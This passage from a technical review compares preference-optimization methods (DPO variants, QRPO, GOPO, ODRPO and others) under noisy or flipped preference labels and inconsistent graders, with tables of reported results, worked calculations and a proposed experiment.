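| Dr. DPO | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

### Tests with random flips

In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) compared these losses on summaries of forum posts and on dialogue from HH-RLHF. They trained Llama 2 7B for one epoch on data with 20, 30 or 40% of the labels reversed, and supplied the reversal rate to cDPO and rDPO. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO on the same noisy data.

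They also tested their own method, in which a small network learns how much weight each pair deserves. It adjusts the weights so that the policy's preference between two responses stays the same when the prompt has been translated into Chinese and back. The table shows how many percentage points each method's win rate was above or below 50%, counting ties as half a win:

| Method | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% | 30% | 40% |
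|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | −21 | −14 | −7 | −17 | −12 | −6 |
| cDPO | −11 | −12 | −7 | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| rDPO | +16 | +21 | +21 | +13 | +16 | +11 |
| Dr. DPO | +22 | +26 | +18 | +20 | +22 | +12 |
| Learned weights | +24 | +26 | +25 | +22 | +30 | +12 |

IPO and cDPO did worse than DPO, which is surprising because both should help with wrong labels. This may be because a single epoch was too short for plain DPO to overfit. IPO and cDPO are also the ones that push m back down once the preferred response is well ahead, while the two established methods that beat DPO are the ones that push harder than DPO at that stage. Some of the differences in results may therefore reflect how far each method moved the model rather than how it handled wrong labels. A run on clean data would help separate these effects, but Qu and colleagues didn't include one.

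The learned weights had their largest lead over the other methods on dialogue with 30% of labels flipped. With 40% flipped, they only matched Dr. DPO, and the network barely distinguished correct labels from reversed ones, giving them average weights of 0.52 and 0.50. On summaries with 30% flipped, a fixed weight of σ(m), which is nearly the same as Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, did about as well as the learned weights.

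Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) got a different result for label smoothing in *PORT*. With 30% of the preference labels flipped in the AlpacaFarm dataset, cDPO's win rate with Llama 2 7B was 60.5%, compared with 56.8% for DPO, 62.1% for rDPO and 61.6% for Dr. DPO. With Qwen3 4B, cDPO was less than a point ahead of DPO. IPO was slightly ahead of DPO on both models.

Their own method, PORT, weights individual tokens instead of whole pairs, on the grounds that a bad answer can contain good passages. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability the policy gives them. It then compares the ranks of the tokens at the same position in the two responses, F_w for the preferred response and F_l for the rejected one, and multiplies that position's contribution to m by

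γ · exp(−ρ(F_l − F_w))

where γ and ρ are settings. If the policy finds the rejected token much more likely than the preferred one, PORT takes this as a hint that the label is wrong and lowers the weight.

PORT had the highest win rate with Llama 2, at 67.6%, and matched the best rival on Qwen3. On HH-RLHF, its lead over DPO grew from 9 points with 20% of labels flipped to 11 at 30% and 13 at 40%. The explanation for these gains is less convincing, because the tenth token of one response may have nothing to do with the tenth token of the other. Also, with the chosen settings (γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3), every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0, so PORT never reduces a token's influence below its normal level. It makes all of m larger, much as a bigger β would, with only modest variation in the weights.

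The HH-RLHF win rates also rise by almost exactly 0.8 points for every 0.01 increase in the share of safe responses, across nearly all methods and noise levels, so each measure is little independent evidence for the other.

### Using the strength of a preference

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) assume that each pair of responses comes with a soft label q, such as the share of annotators who chose the first response or a judge's estimated probability. Their method, DPO-PRO, allows for an error in q of up to √(ρq(1 − q)) and trains on the value in that range that is worst for the current policy. If the range includes 0.5, the policy gains nothing by favouring either response. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO therefore in effect treats all soft labels between about 0.35 and 0.65 as ties, and a label of 0.74 becomes 0.60.

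When q is 0 or 1, the range has no width and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. In an ordinary dataset with one label per pair, q is always 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO does not protect against a wrong label unless the developer smooths the labels first.

Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback, using a reward model to produce the soft labels. To add noise at level α, they replaced each q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). The table gives win rates in per cent against the dataset's preferred responses:

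| Method | Reward model, α = 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO does best at every noise level when the reward model is the judge, but DPO and Dr. DPO both do better at 0.3. DPO-PRO's advantage at 0.6 is little evidence of how well it learns from mostly correct labels. At that level, a true preference of 0.9 becomes a soft label of 0.42, so every label favours the wrong response. All the labels also lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 treats as ties. Its ideal policy would therefore learn nothing from such data, which is the right outcome when labels are mostly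 reversed.

A second task used Llama 3 8B to write reward functions that decide which mothers in a health programme receive phone calls. When trained on clean labels, plain DPO won 55% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40% and DPO-PRO 35%. With noisy labels (α = 0.3), the order reversed, with plain DPO winning 45%, Dr. DPO 55% and DPO-PRO 64%. It's hard to see why noise should raise DPO-PRO's win rate by 29 points, and chance may account for much of the change.

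### Reversing suspect labels

A reversed label is as informative as a correct one to anyone who knows it is reversed, so down-weighting it wastes information. PLC-DPO, a method by Cho and colleagues, tries to flip such labels back. It also allows for a third case, in which the pair carries no useful preference either way.

PLC-DPO first calculates how many standard deviations each pair's m is above or below the running average. A value well above average counts as evidence that the label is correct, a value well below as evidence that it is reversed, and a value near the average as evidence of a tie. The method converts this evidence into three weights that sum to one, and uses them to mix the losses L₊, L₋, and log(1 + exp(|m|)), the last of which pulls m towards zero. With equal starting weights, "reversed" gets 91% of the total for a pair one standard deviation below average. The method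 uses plain DPO for the first part of training, while m is still uninformative, and gives the correction less influence when the three weights are close.

Measuring against the average means that some pairs always look reversed. With only 5% of labels corrupted, the "reversed" weight still averaged 0.27.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on two further preference datasets, and used a reward model to compare each method with plain DPO trained on the same labels. ROPO, one of the rivals, alternates noise-tolerant training with removing suspect pairs. The figures are average win rates over three benchmarks, so 50 means level with DPO:

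| Method | Nectar, original labels | 20% flips | 30% flips | ORPO-mix, original labels | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.9 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |

On UltraFeedback with its original labels, PLC-DPO averaged 60.7% across three models and seven benchmarks. This may mean that many of those labels are wrong, or that PLC-DPO moved the policy towards responses that the judge scores highly. The judge in these tests was the same reward model whose rankings contradicted 22.9% of the labels. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO won 57% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 61% on another benchmark.

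PLC-DPO's loss for ties contributed less than its loss for reversed labels. In a test with a smaller model, removing the tie loss lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversed loss lowered it to 51.6%. The tie loss should matter more when ties are common. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally rated responses, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8 points to 19.

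It is worse at recognising human disagreement. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs where annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they disagreed and 0.100 where most called a tie.

### The size of the gains, and the cost on clean data

How far a method beats plain DPO depends heavily on who tested it. At 30% noise, Dr. DPO beat plain DPO by 22 to 26 points in Qu's experiments, 5 to 7 in Zhu's, 2 to 4 in Cho's, and 1 to 3 on UltraFeedback in Kim's. The measures differ, since Qu and Cho compared the two methods head to head while Zhu and Kim compared each with other responses. Even so, Dr. DPO's results vary more between research groups than the results of rDPO, Dr. DPO and the learned weights differ from one another in Qu's tests.

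With 20% of preference labels flipped, the better methods beat DPO by 6 to 12 points in Cho's tests on Nectar and ORPO-mix, and PLC-DPO beat it by 21 points on UltraFeedback. The largest leads over DPO at that rate were 9 points in Zhu's tests and 22 to 24 points in Qu's. With 40% flipped, the largest leads in Qu's and Zhu's tests ranged from 12 to 25 points.

Random variation in training can explain some of the smaller leads. Cho and colleagues trained plain DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with one of those runs. The average win rate was 47 to 48% on two benchmarks and 41% on a third, which has only 80 prompts.

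With the original labels, robust methods often gain nothing and sometimes do worse. On Nectar, ROPO won only 26% of comparisons against DPO, and PLC-DPO was exactly level with DPO. Both robust methods had large losses on Kim's health task. rDPO has the clearest theoretical problem. If it assumes an ε of 0.2 when no labels are flipped, it turns a true preference of 0.9 into 1.17, which is above 1, so the target is infinite. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate risks this kind of harm for protection that may not be needed.

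### Flips that are not random

Annotators are more likely to misjudge a close pair than an obvious one. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by making the chance of a flipped label depend on the gap in true reward. At a comparable overall noise level of 40%, PORT's lead over DPO shrank from 12.5 points to 9, and Dr. DPO's from 8 to 5. In theory, this kind of noise is fairly harmless because the recorded preferences still follow a Bradley–Terry model, with every reward smaller by the same factor. Lowering β by that factor would therefore undo the effect.

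Methods that try to detect wrong labels can fail when the errors fall on hard pairs. With 20% of labels reversed at random, PLC-DPO's "reversed" weight identified them with an AUROC of 0.73. When Cho and colleagues reversed labels on hard pairs, the AUROC was 0.49 at a 20% flip rate, no better than guessing. At a 5% rate it was 0.29, meaning the weight was usually higher for untouched labels than for reversed ones.

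Systematic bias does more damage because it can reverse the majority. Suppose 90% of people would prefer the better response on a careful reading, but when the worse response is longer, 60% of those people choose it by mistake. Then only 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the labels for such pairs favour the better response. If this affects a third of all pairs, the overall flip rate is 18%, lower than in most of the tests above, but DPO will learn the wrong preference on every affected pair and become more confident in it as more labels of the same kind are collected.

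The corrections can make this worse. Given the correct overall error rate of 0.18, rDPO turns the 36% into 28%, which is further from the true value. Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels that agree with the policy, so once the policy has learned to favour longer responses, it treats the remaining correct labels as outliers. PLC-DPO would start to reverse them. The consistency test that Qu and colleagues use wouldn't catch the problem either, because translating the prompt into another language and back doesn't change the responses or their lengths.

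Detecting a bias that the labels share requires some labels without it. Qu and colleagues also trained their weighting network on a small set of checked pairs, 256 for summaries and 512 for dialogue, instead of using the translation test. When labels were flipped at random, the two methods gave similar results, and the checked set did better in only some settings. It should have a clearer advantage when labels are biased, but they didn't test that. The checkers would also need to be free of the bias. In their experiments, three language models checked the pairs, and language models acting as judges also tend to favour long answers.

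## How quantile methods respond to noisy labels and scores

DPO trains the policy directly on preference labels, so a reversed label pushes it towards the wrong response. In QRPO, a wrong label changes the reward model, which changes the scores of the training response and the reference responses. Only the order of those scores affects the policy. Some errors disappear during these steps and others grow. Experiments have tested only parts of this process, so much of what follows relies on mathematical reasoning.

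### From a wrong label to a wrong rank

Any strictly increasing distortion of the scores preserves their ranks, so it doesn't change QRPO's ideal policy. Uniform random label flips have much the same effect as such a distortion. With a flip rate ε below 0.5, a response that should beat another with probability p wins a share ε + (1 − 2ε)p of the recorded comparisons. Given unlimited data that cover all pairs equally, Bradley–Terry training orders responses by their average chance of winning. Flips change every response's average by the same increasing function, so the order stays the same.

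If three equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and 20% of the preference labels are flipped, the best-fitting scores are 0, 0.79 and 1.58. Training directly on the original rewards with β = 1 should make the best response 55 times as likely as the worst, compared with 4.9 times for the shrunken scores. The quantile rewards are 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in both cases.

In real, limited datasets, flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores without shrinking the reward model's other errors, so close responses swap places more often. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) gives some idea of how often, using four reward models trained on each of four preference datasets with 30% of the labels flipped. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and 13 of the 16 kept more than 90%. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, so the gaps shrank more than the order changed.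 These percentages make the models look more robust than they were, because a model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing. The order of several samples from one reference policy may also change more easily than the order of test pairs, because such samples are often similar in quality.

Other tests of reward models also show a gradual decline as label noise increases. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a Llama 3.1 8B reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench after a quarter of its training labels were replaced with random ones, close to its noise-free result. With half replaced, it scored 75.7%. Aouad and colleagues repeated their scaling experiments with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noise-free ones. The trend persisted, though with a slightly looser fit, and they suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out.

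Ignoring the size of the gaps also has a drawback, because small gaps can mean that the reward model has learned little. If half of all labels are flipped, the data contain no information about preferences. With enough data, the fitted scores would be nearly equal, and a policy trained directly on them would barely change. Ranking would stretch the remaining differences over the whole range from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, QRPO's ideal policy would still end up at a KL divergence of 1.3 from the reference policy, in an arbitrary direction.

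Label flips that depend on the responses can change the order in which the responses are ranked. If annotators misread long answers so often that only 36% of labels favour the better response, the reward model will score that response below the worse one, and QRPO will rank it lower too.

### Outlying scores

A quantile reward can't exceed 1, so a response can be at most about 1/β times as likely under QRPO's ideal policy as under the reference policy, however high its score. Raw scores impose no fixed limit. At β = 0.1, a raw-score error of 1 point changes a response's probability relative to the others by a factor of 22,000, and an error of 2 points by a factor of nearly 500 million.

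The limit applies only to the final probability, so the mistake itself can be larger. If an outlying score puts a median response at the top, its target rises from 0.07 to 10 times its reference probability, which is about 150 times too high.

The limit also offers little protection at small β. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses share a flaw and the reward model scores them above all others. QRPO's ideal policy would produce these responses 9.5% of the time with β = 0.1, 63% of the time with β = 0.01, and 96% of the time with β = 0.003. When Matrenok and colleagues varied β, they got the highest reward at 0.003.

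An outlier among the n reference rewards can change the estimated rank by at most 1/n. With β = 0.1, this changes the target probability by a factor of at most 1.65 if n = 20, and at most 28 if n = 3.

### Random errors in the scores

Random scoring errors pull ranks towards the middle. If the true scores of the reference policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution, a training response with a true score of 1 has a correct rank of Φ(1) = 0.84, where Φ is the standard normal CDF. Now suppose every score, including the reference rewards, has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1.

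The training response's lead over a random reference response still averages 1. The variance of that lead is now 3: 1 from differences in quality among the reference responses and 1 from each of the two scoring errors. The expected rank is therefore

Φ(1/√3) = 0.72

For other true scores and error sizes, the expected ranks are:

| True score | No error | Error s.d. 0.5 | Error s.d. 1 | Error s.d. 2 |
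|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The drop from 0.84 to 0.72 matters because, with β = 0.1, QRPO makes a response more likely only if its rank is above 0.77. The correct rank puts this response in the top sixth and sets its target at twice its reference probability, but the expected noisy rank sets the target at 0.6 times its reference probability.

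The rank from a single noisy score varies around this average. About two-thirds of the time, it will fall between 0.50 and 0.92, which corresponds to targets between 0.07 and 4.5 times the reference probability. Sampling more reference responses doesn't correct this, because the extra scores are just as noisy. Scoring every response four times and averaging would halve the errors and raise the expected rank to 0.79.

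QRPO's formula for Z still holds because noisy scores also have evenly spread ranks. The ideal policy therefore moves as far from the reference policy as it would with exact scores, but its average true score rises less. In this example, with β = 0.1, it rises by about 1.1 instead of 1.5.

### Errors that favour one kind of response

Using more reference rewards or averaging repeated scores doesn't remove a systematic bias, because the bias affects every score. Suppose a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of extra length, and length is unrelated to quality. A response of median quality that is two standard deviations longer than usual gets a rank of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 instead of 0.50.

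A bias towards long answers cancels if all the responses to a prompt have the same length. But if the responses are equally good and differ only in length, ranking magnifies even a slight bias, as it does any small gap in scores.

Matrenok and colleagues found no length bias in one QRPO model. REBEL, which does not use ranks, also showed none, so the finding is not evidence that ranks filter out length bias.

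### Ranks compared with raw scores

The closest published comparison uses ranks in online training. GRPO gives each response in a group an advantage equal to its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

One outlier can change the advantage of every other response. In the list of ten scores from −1.2 to 7.0, the second-best response, at 2.6, has an advantage of 0.57. If the reward model had scored the top response 70 instead of 7.0, the second-best response would have an advantage of −0.24, and training would discourage that response.

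*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces these advantages with evenly spaced values, from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. The second-best of ten responses gets 1.56 whether the top score is 7 or 70. The method ranks responses within a group sampled from the current policy rather than against a fixed reference policy. The noise in the experiments comes from the errors of a learned reward model.

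The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, sampling eight responses per prompt. GOPO earned higher rewards than GRPO throughout training on summarisation and chat, and an AI judge usually preferred its responses to GRPO's from the same training step. The 8-billion-parameter GOPO summariser reached GRPO's final validation reward early, and at that point the judge preferred its summaries to those of the finished GRPO model 52% of the time.

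Part of this speed may come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues calculate that the random part of GOPO's gradient has a mean square 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) times as large as GRPO's, where G is the group size. For groups of eight responses, the ratio is about 1.7, and they note that the KL divergence rises steeply as a result. Rescaling the ranks to have the same variance as GRPO's advantages would show how much of the gain comes from ranking.

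### Inconsistent AI graders

An AI grader may score the same answer differently each time. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scoring every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. They used Kendall's W to measure how well the 16 rankings agreed, where 1 means the rankings are identical and values close to 0 mean they are unrelated. The median was 0.614. In the worst cases, repeated grades for one response had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

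A W of 0.614 implies an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two gradings. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the errors is about 0.8 times that of the true quality, which is close to the worked example. But the eight responses all came from one 7-billion-parameter model, and even small errors lower W when responses are similar in quality.

ODRPO (Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization) turns each score into a series of yes-or-no results: whether it is at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. It uses the group's distribution of scores to find the share that passes each threshold. It then computes a separate advantage for each threshold and adds them up. One weighting, Gini, emphasises higher thresholds and those that about half the group passes. Another, Gini-Median, also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median.

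Patel and colleagues say that this prevents one wrong score from distorting the whole update. A small calculation shows that it depends on the weights and on the direction of the error. Suppose four responses deserve a 5 and four deserve a 6, so their correct GRPO advantages are −1 and +1. The table shows what happens to the correctly graded 5s if the grader gives one of the 6s a 1, and to the correctly graded 6s if it gives one of the 5s a 10. All advantages are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1:

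| Method | The 5s, after a 6 becomes a 1 | The 6s, after a 5 becomes a 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | −1 | +1 |
| GRPO | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| ODRPO, equal weights | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| ODRPO, Gini | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Ranks, with ties averaged | −0.48 | +0.48 |

With equal weights, ODRPO does slightly worse than GRPO, because a mistaken score of 1 fails several thresholds and each failure counts separately. ODRPO's weighting helps when a score is too low but does little when it is too high. Only plain ranks keep the right sign in both cases.

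Models trained using ODRPO with Gini-Median weights scored 1.5% to 3.3% higher on average across three benchmarks than those trained with GRPO or a related method, MaxRL. The largest gain on any benchmark was in factual grounding, where the score rose from 14.2% to 16.3%, a relative increase of 14.8%. On AlpacaEval, both models tested gained only about one percentage point over GRPO, which is less than the sampling error on 805 questions.

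Patel and colleagues also tested whether repeated grading would help, by taking the most common of up to 32 scores for each response. ODRPO's lead over MaxRL on AlpacaEval was 4 points with one score per response and more than 5 with 32. If that lead came from handling random grading errors, it should have shrunk as voting removed them. Voting alone raised MaxRL from 53.2% to 54.6% at best. Random inconsistency therefore seems to have done little harm in this setting, and most of ODRPO's gain probably comes from something other than handling it.

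One possible explanation is the way ODRPO combines the thresholds. Patel and colleagues prove that GRPO's updates need not maximise any fixed objective when scores have more than two levels, whereas ODRPO's basic version does maximise one. But the Gini-Median weights and the normalisation used in the experiments both break that guarantee, so the guarantee can't fully explain the results either.

### Quantiles as a baseline

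*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a quantile of the group's rewards, where GRPO subtracts their average. The rewards come from checking maths answers, so each is 1 or 0, and the "outliers" are rare correct answers rather than wrong labels.

Wu and colleagues designed their quantile baseline to keep the policy's randomness from rising or falling too far. With their default, the 0.4 quantile, the baseline is 0 if at most 60% of the answers are correct and 1 otherwise. Training therefore reinforces only the correct answers on hard problems and discourages only the wrong answers on easy ones. About 80% of responses get an advantage of zero.

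Adding it to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's single-attempt accuracy from 39.7% to 48.2% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and from 32.7% to 34.9% on the 2025 one. The gain didn't carry over to every recipe; with another way of controlling randomness, accuracy on the 2024 contest fell from 44.9% to 44.7%.

Wrong labels could make this method worse. Suppose one of eight wrong answers to a very hard problem is marked correct. Under GRPO it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. With the quantile baseline, it gets 3.02 and the others get zero, so the method learns only from the mislabelled answer. On an easy problem, the method learns only from answers marked wrong. If 95% of answers are correct and the checker reverses 5% of its verdicts, half of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

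### Quantiles in the value model

PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the response so far. Each token's advantage depends on how much better the outcome is than the value model predicted. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) replaces this single prediction with 200 quantiles, averaged over three output layers. It leaves the rewards unchanged, and the policy still learns from one average advantage per token.

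The noise comes from imperfect supervision. For maths and science problems, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each question five times and treated the most common answer as correct. Majority voting removes occasional mistakes but not those the model makes consistently, so many of the errors in these labels are systematic. For dialogue, they used a learned reward model.

After training on science questions, DVPO averaged 39.6% on seven maths and science benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 34.6% for the starting model. After training on maths it averaged 39.7%, compared with 34.7% for PPO. In dialogue, DVPO scored 86.8% and PPO 85.2%, but the starting model already scored 86.3%.

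Quantile regression alone doesn't explain DVPO's gains. In the science experiment, a value model trained only by quantile regression reached 36.6%, slightly below PPO. DVPO beat PPO after Zhu and colleagues added losses that made the three output layers agree, narrowed the lower tail of the distribution and widened the upper tail. More than 90% of the improvement from these losses came from two maths contests with only 70 problems in total. *VRPO* (2026) reports similar advantages over PPO and GRPO on the same kinds of task, using a value model that filters noise in other ways.

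Outside language models, *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) includes a test with noise added to rewards. The task was to estimate a policy's performance from recorded data, without training a policy. The quantile method's estimates changed little as the noise grew. Other methods that predict distributions were much less stable, so predicting a distribution was not enough by itself to make the estimates stable.

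### The missing experiment

We found no test that compares QRPO or QRM with DPO and its robust variants on deliberately flipped labels. The setup that Coste and colleagues used for ensembles would suit such a test. Researchers would use its gold reward model to produce the correct labels, flip a known share of them, from 0 to 50%, and then use the same model to evaluate the resulting policies.

QRPO needs scores, so the flipped labels would have to train a reward model first. A fair test therefore has to separate the benefit of ranking from the benefit of a reward model, which can average out isolated mistakes. It should compare at least four kinds of training:

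- DPO, rDPO with the correct flip rate, and Dr. DPO, all on the flipped pairs
- DPO on the same pairs after a reward model trained on the flipped labels has relabelled them
- REBEL on that reward model's raw scores
- QRPO on the same scores, with at least 20 reference rewards per prompt.

If QRPO beat the first group but not DPO on relabelled pairs, the reward model would explain the improvement. Comparing QRPO with REBEL would help show whether ranks do better than raw scores, although REBEL also differs in learning from pairs. Ranks and raw scores move the policy by different amounts at the same β, so each method needs its own search over β, and the comparison needs to be at equal KL divergence. Each method also needs several random seeds.

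The label flips should include random flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and flips that favour longer responses. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a harsher case, in which an attacker chooses flips to steer DPO towards a particular policy. Separate runs should keep the labels clean and add random errors to the scores, to test the predicted drop in rank from 0.84 to 0.72. For right-or-wrong rewards, a natural comparison would be the version of GRPO designed for noisy rewards in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025).

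QRM learns from ratings, so a test of how it handles noise should corrupt ratings instead of preference labels. With noisy ratings, the median may be a better reward than the average of the quantiles, which QRM normally uses. If 12% of a response's ratings are mistaken 2s and the rest are 9s, the median is still 9. But the median can't correct a bias that affects most of the ratings.

A small pilot study could use the dataset from *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), which pairs images of handwritten digits, uses the digit as the true reward, and flips 10 to 40% of the labels. Because every correct rank is known, researchers could directly measure how many flipped labels it takes to change the order.

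The 50% condition would be the clearest test of what information is lost when scores are converted to ranks. With plenty of data, a policy trained on raw scores should stay close to the reference policy, because the reward model would give all responses nearly the same score. A policy trained with QRPO should move as far from the reference policy as it does with perfect labels, but without improving.
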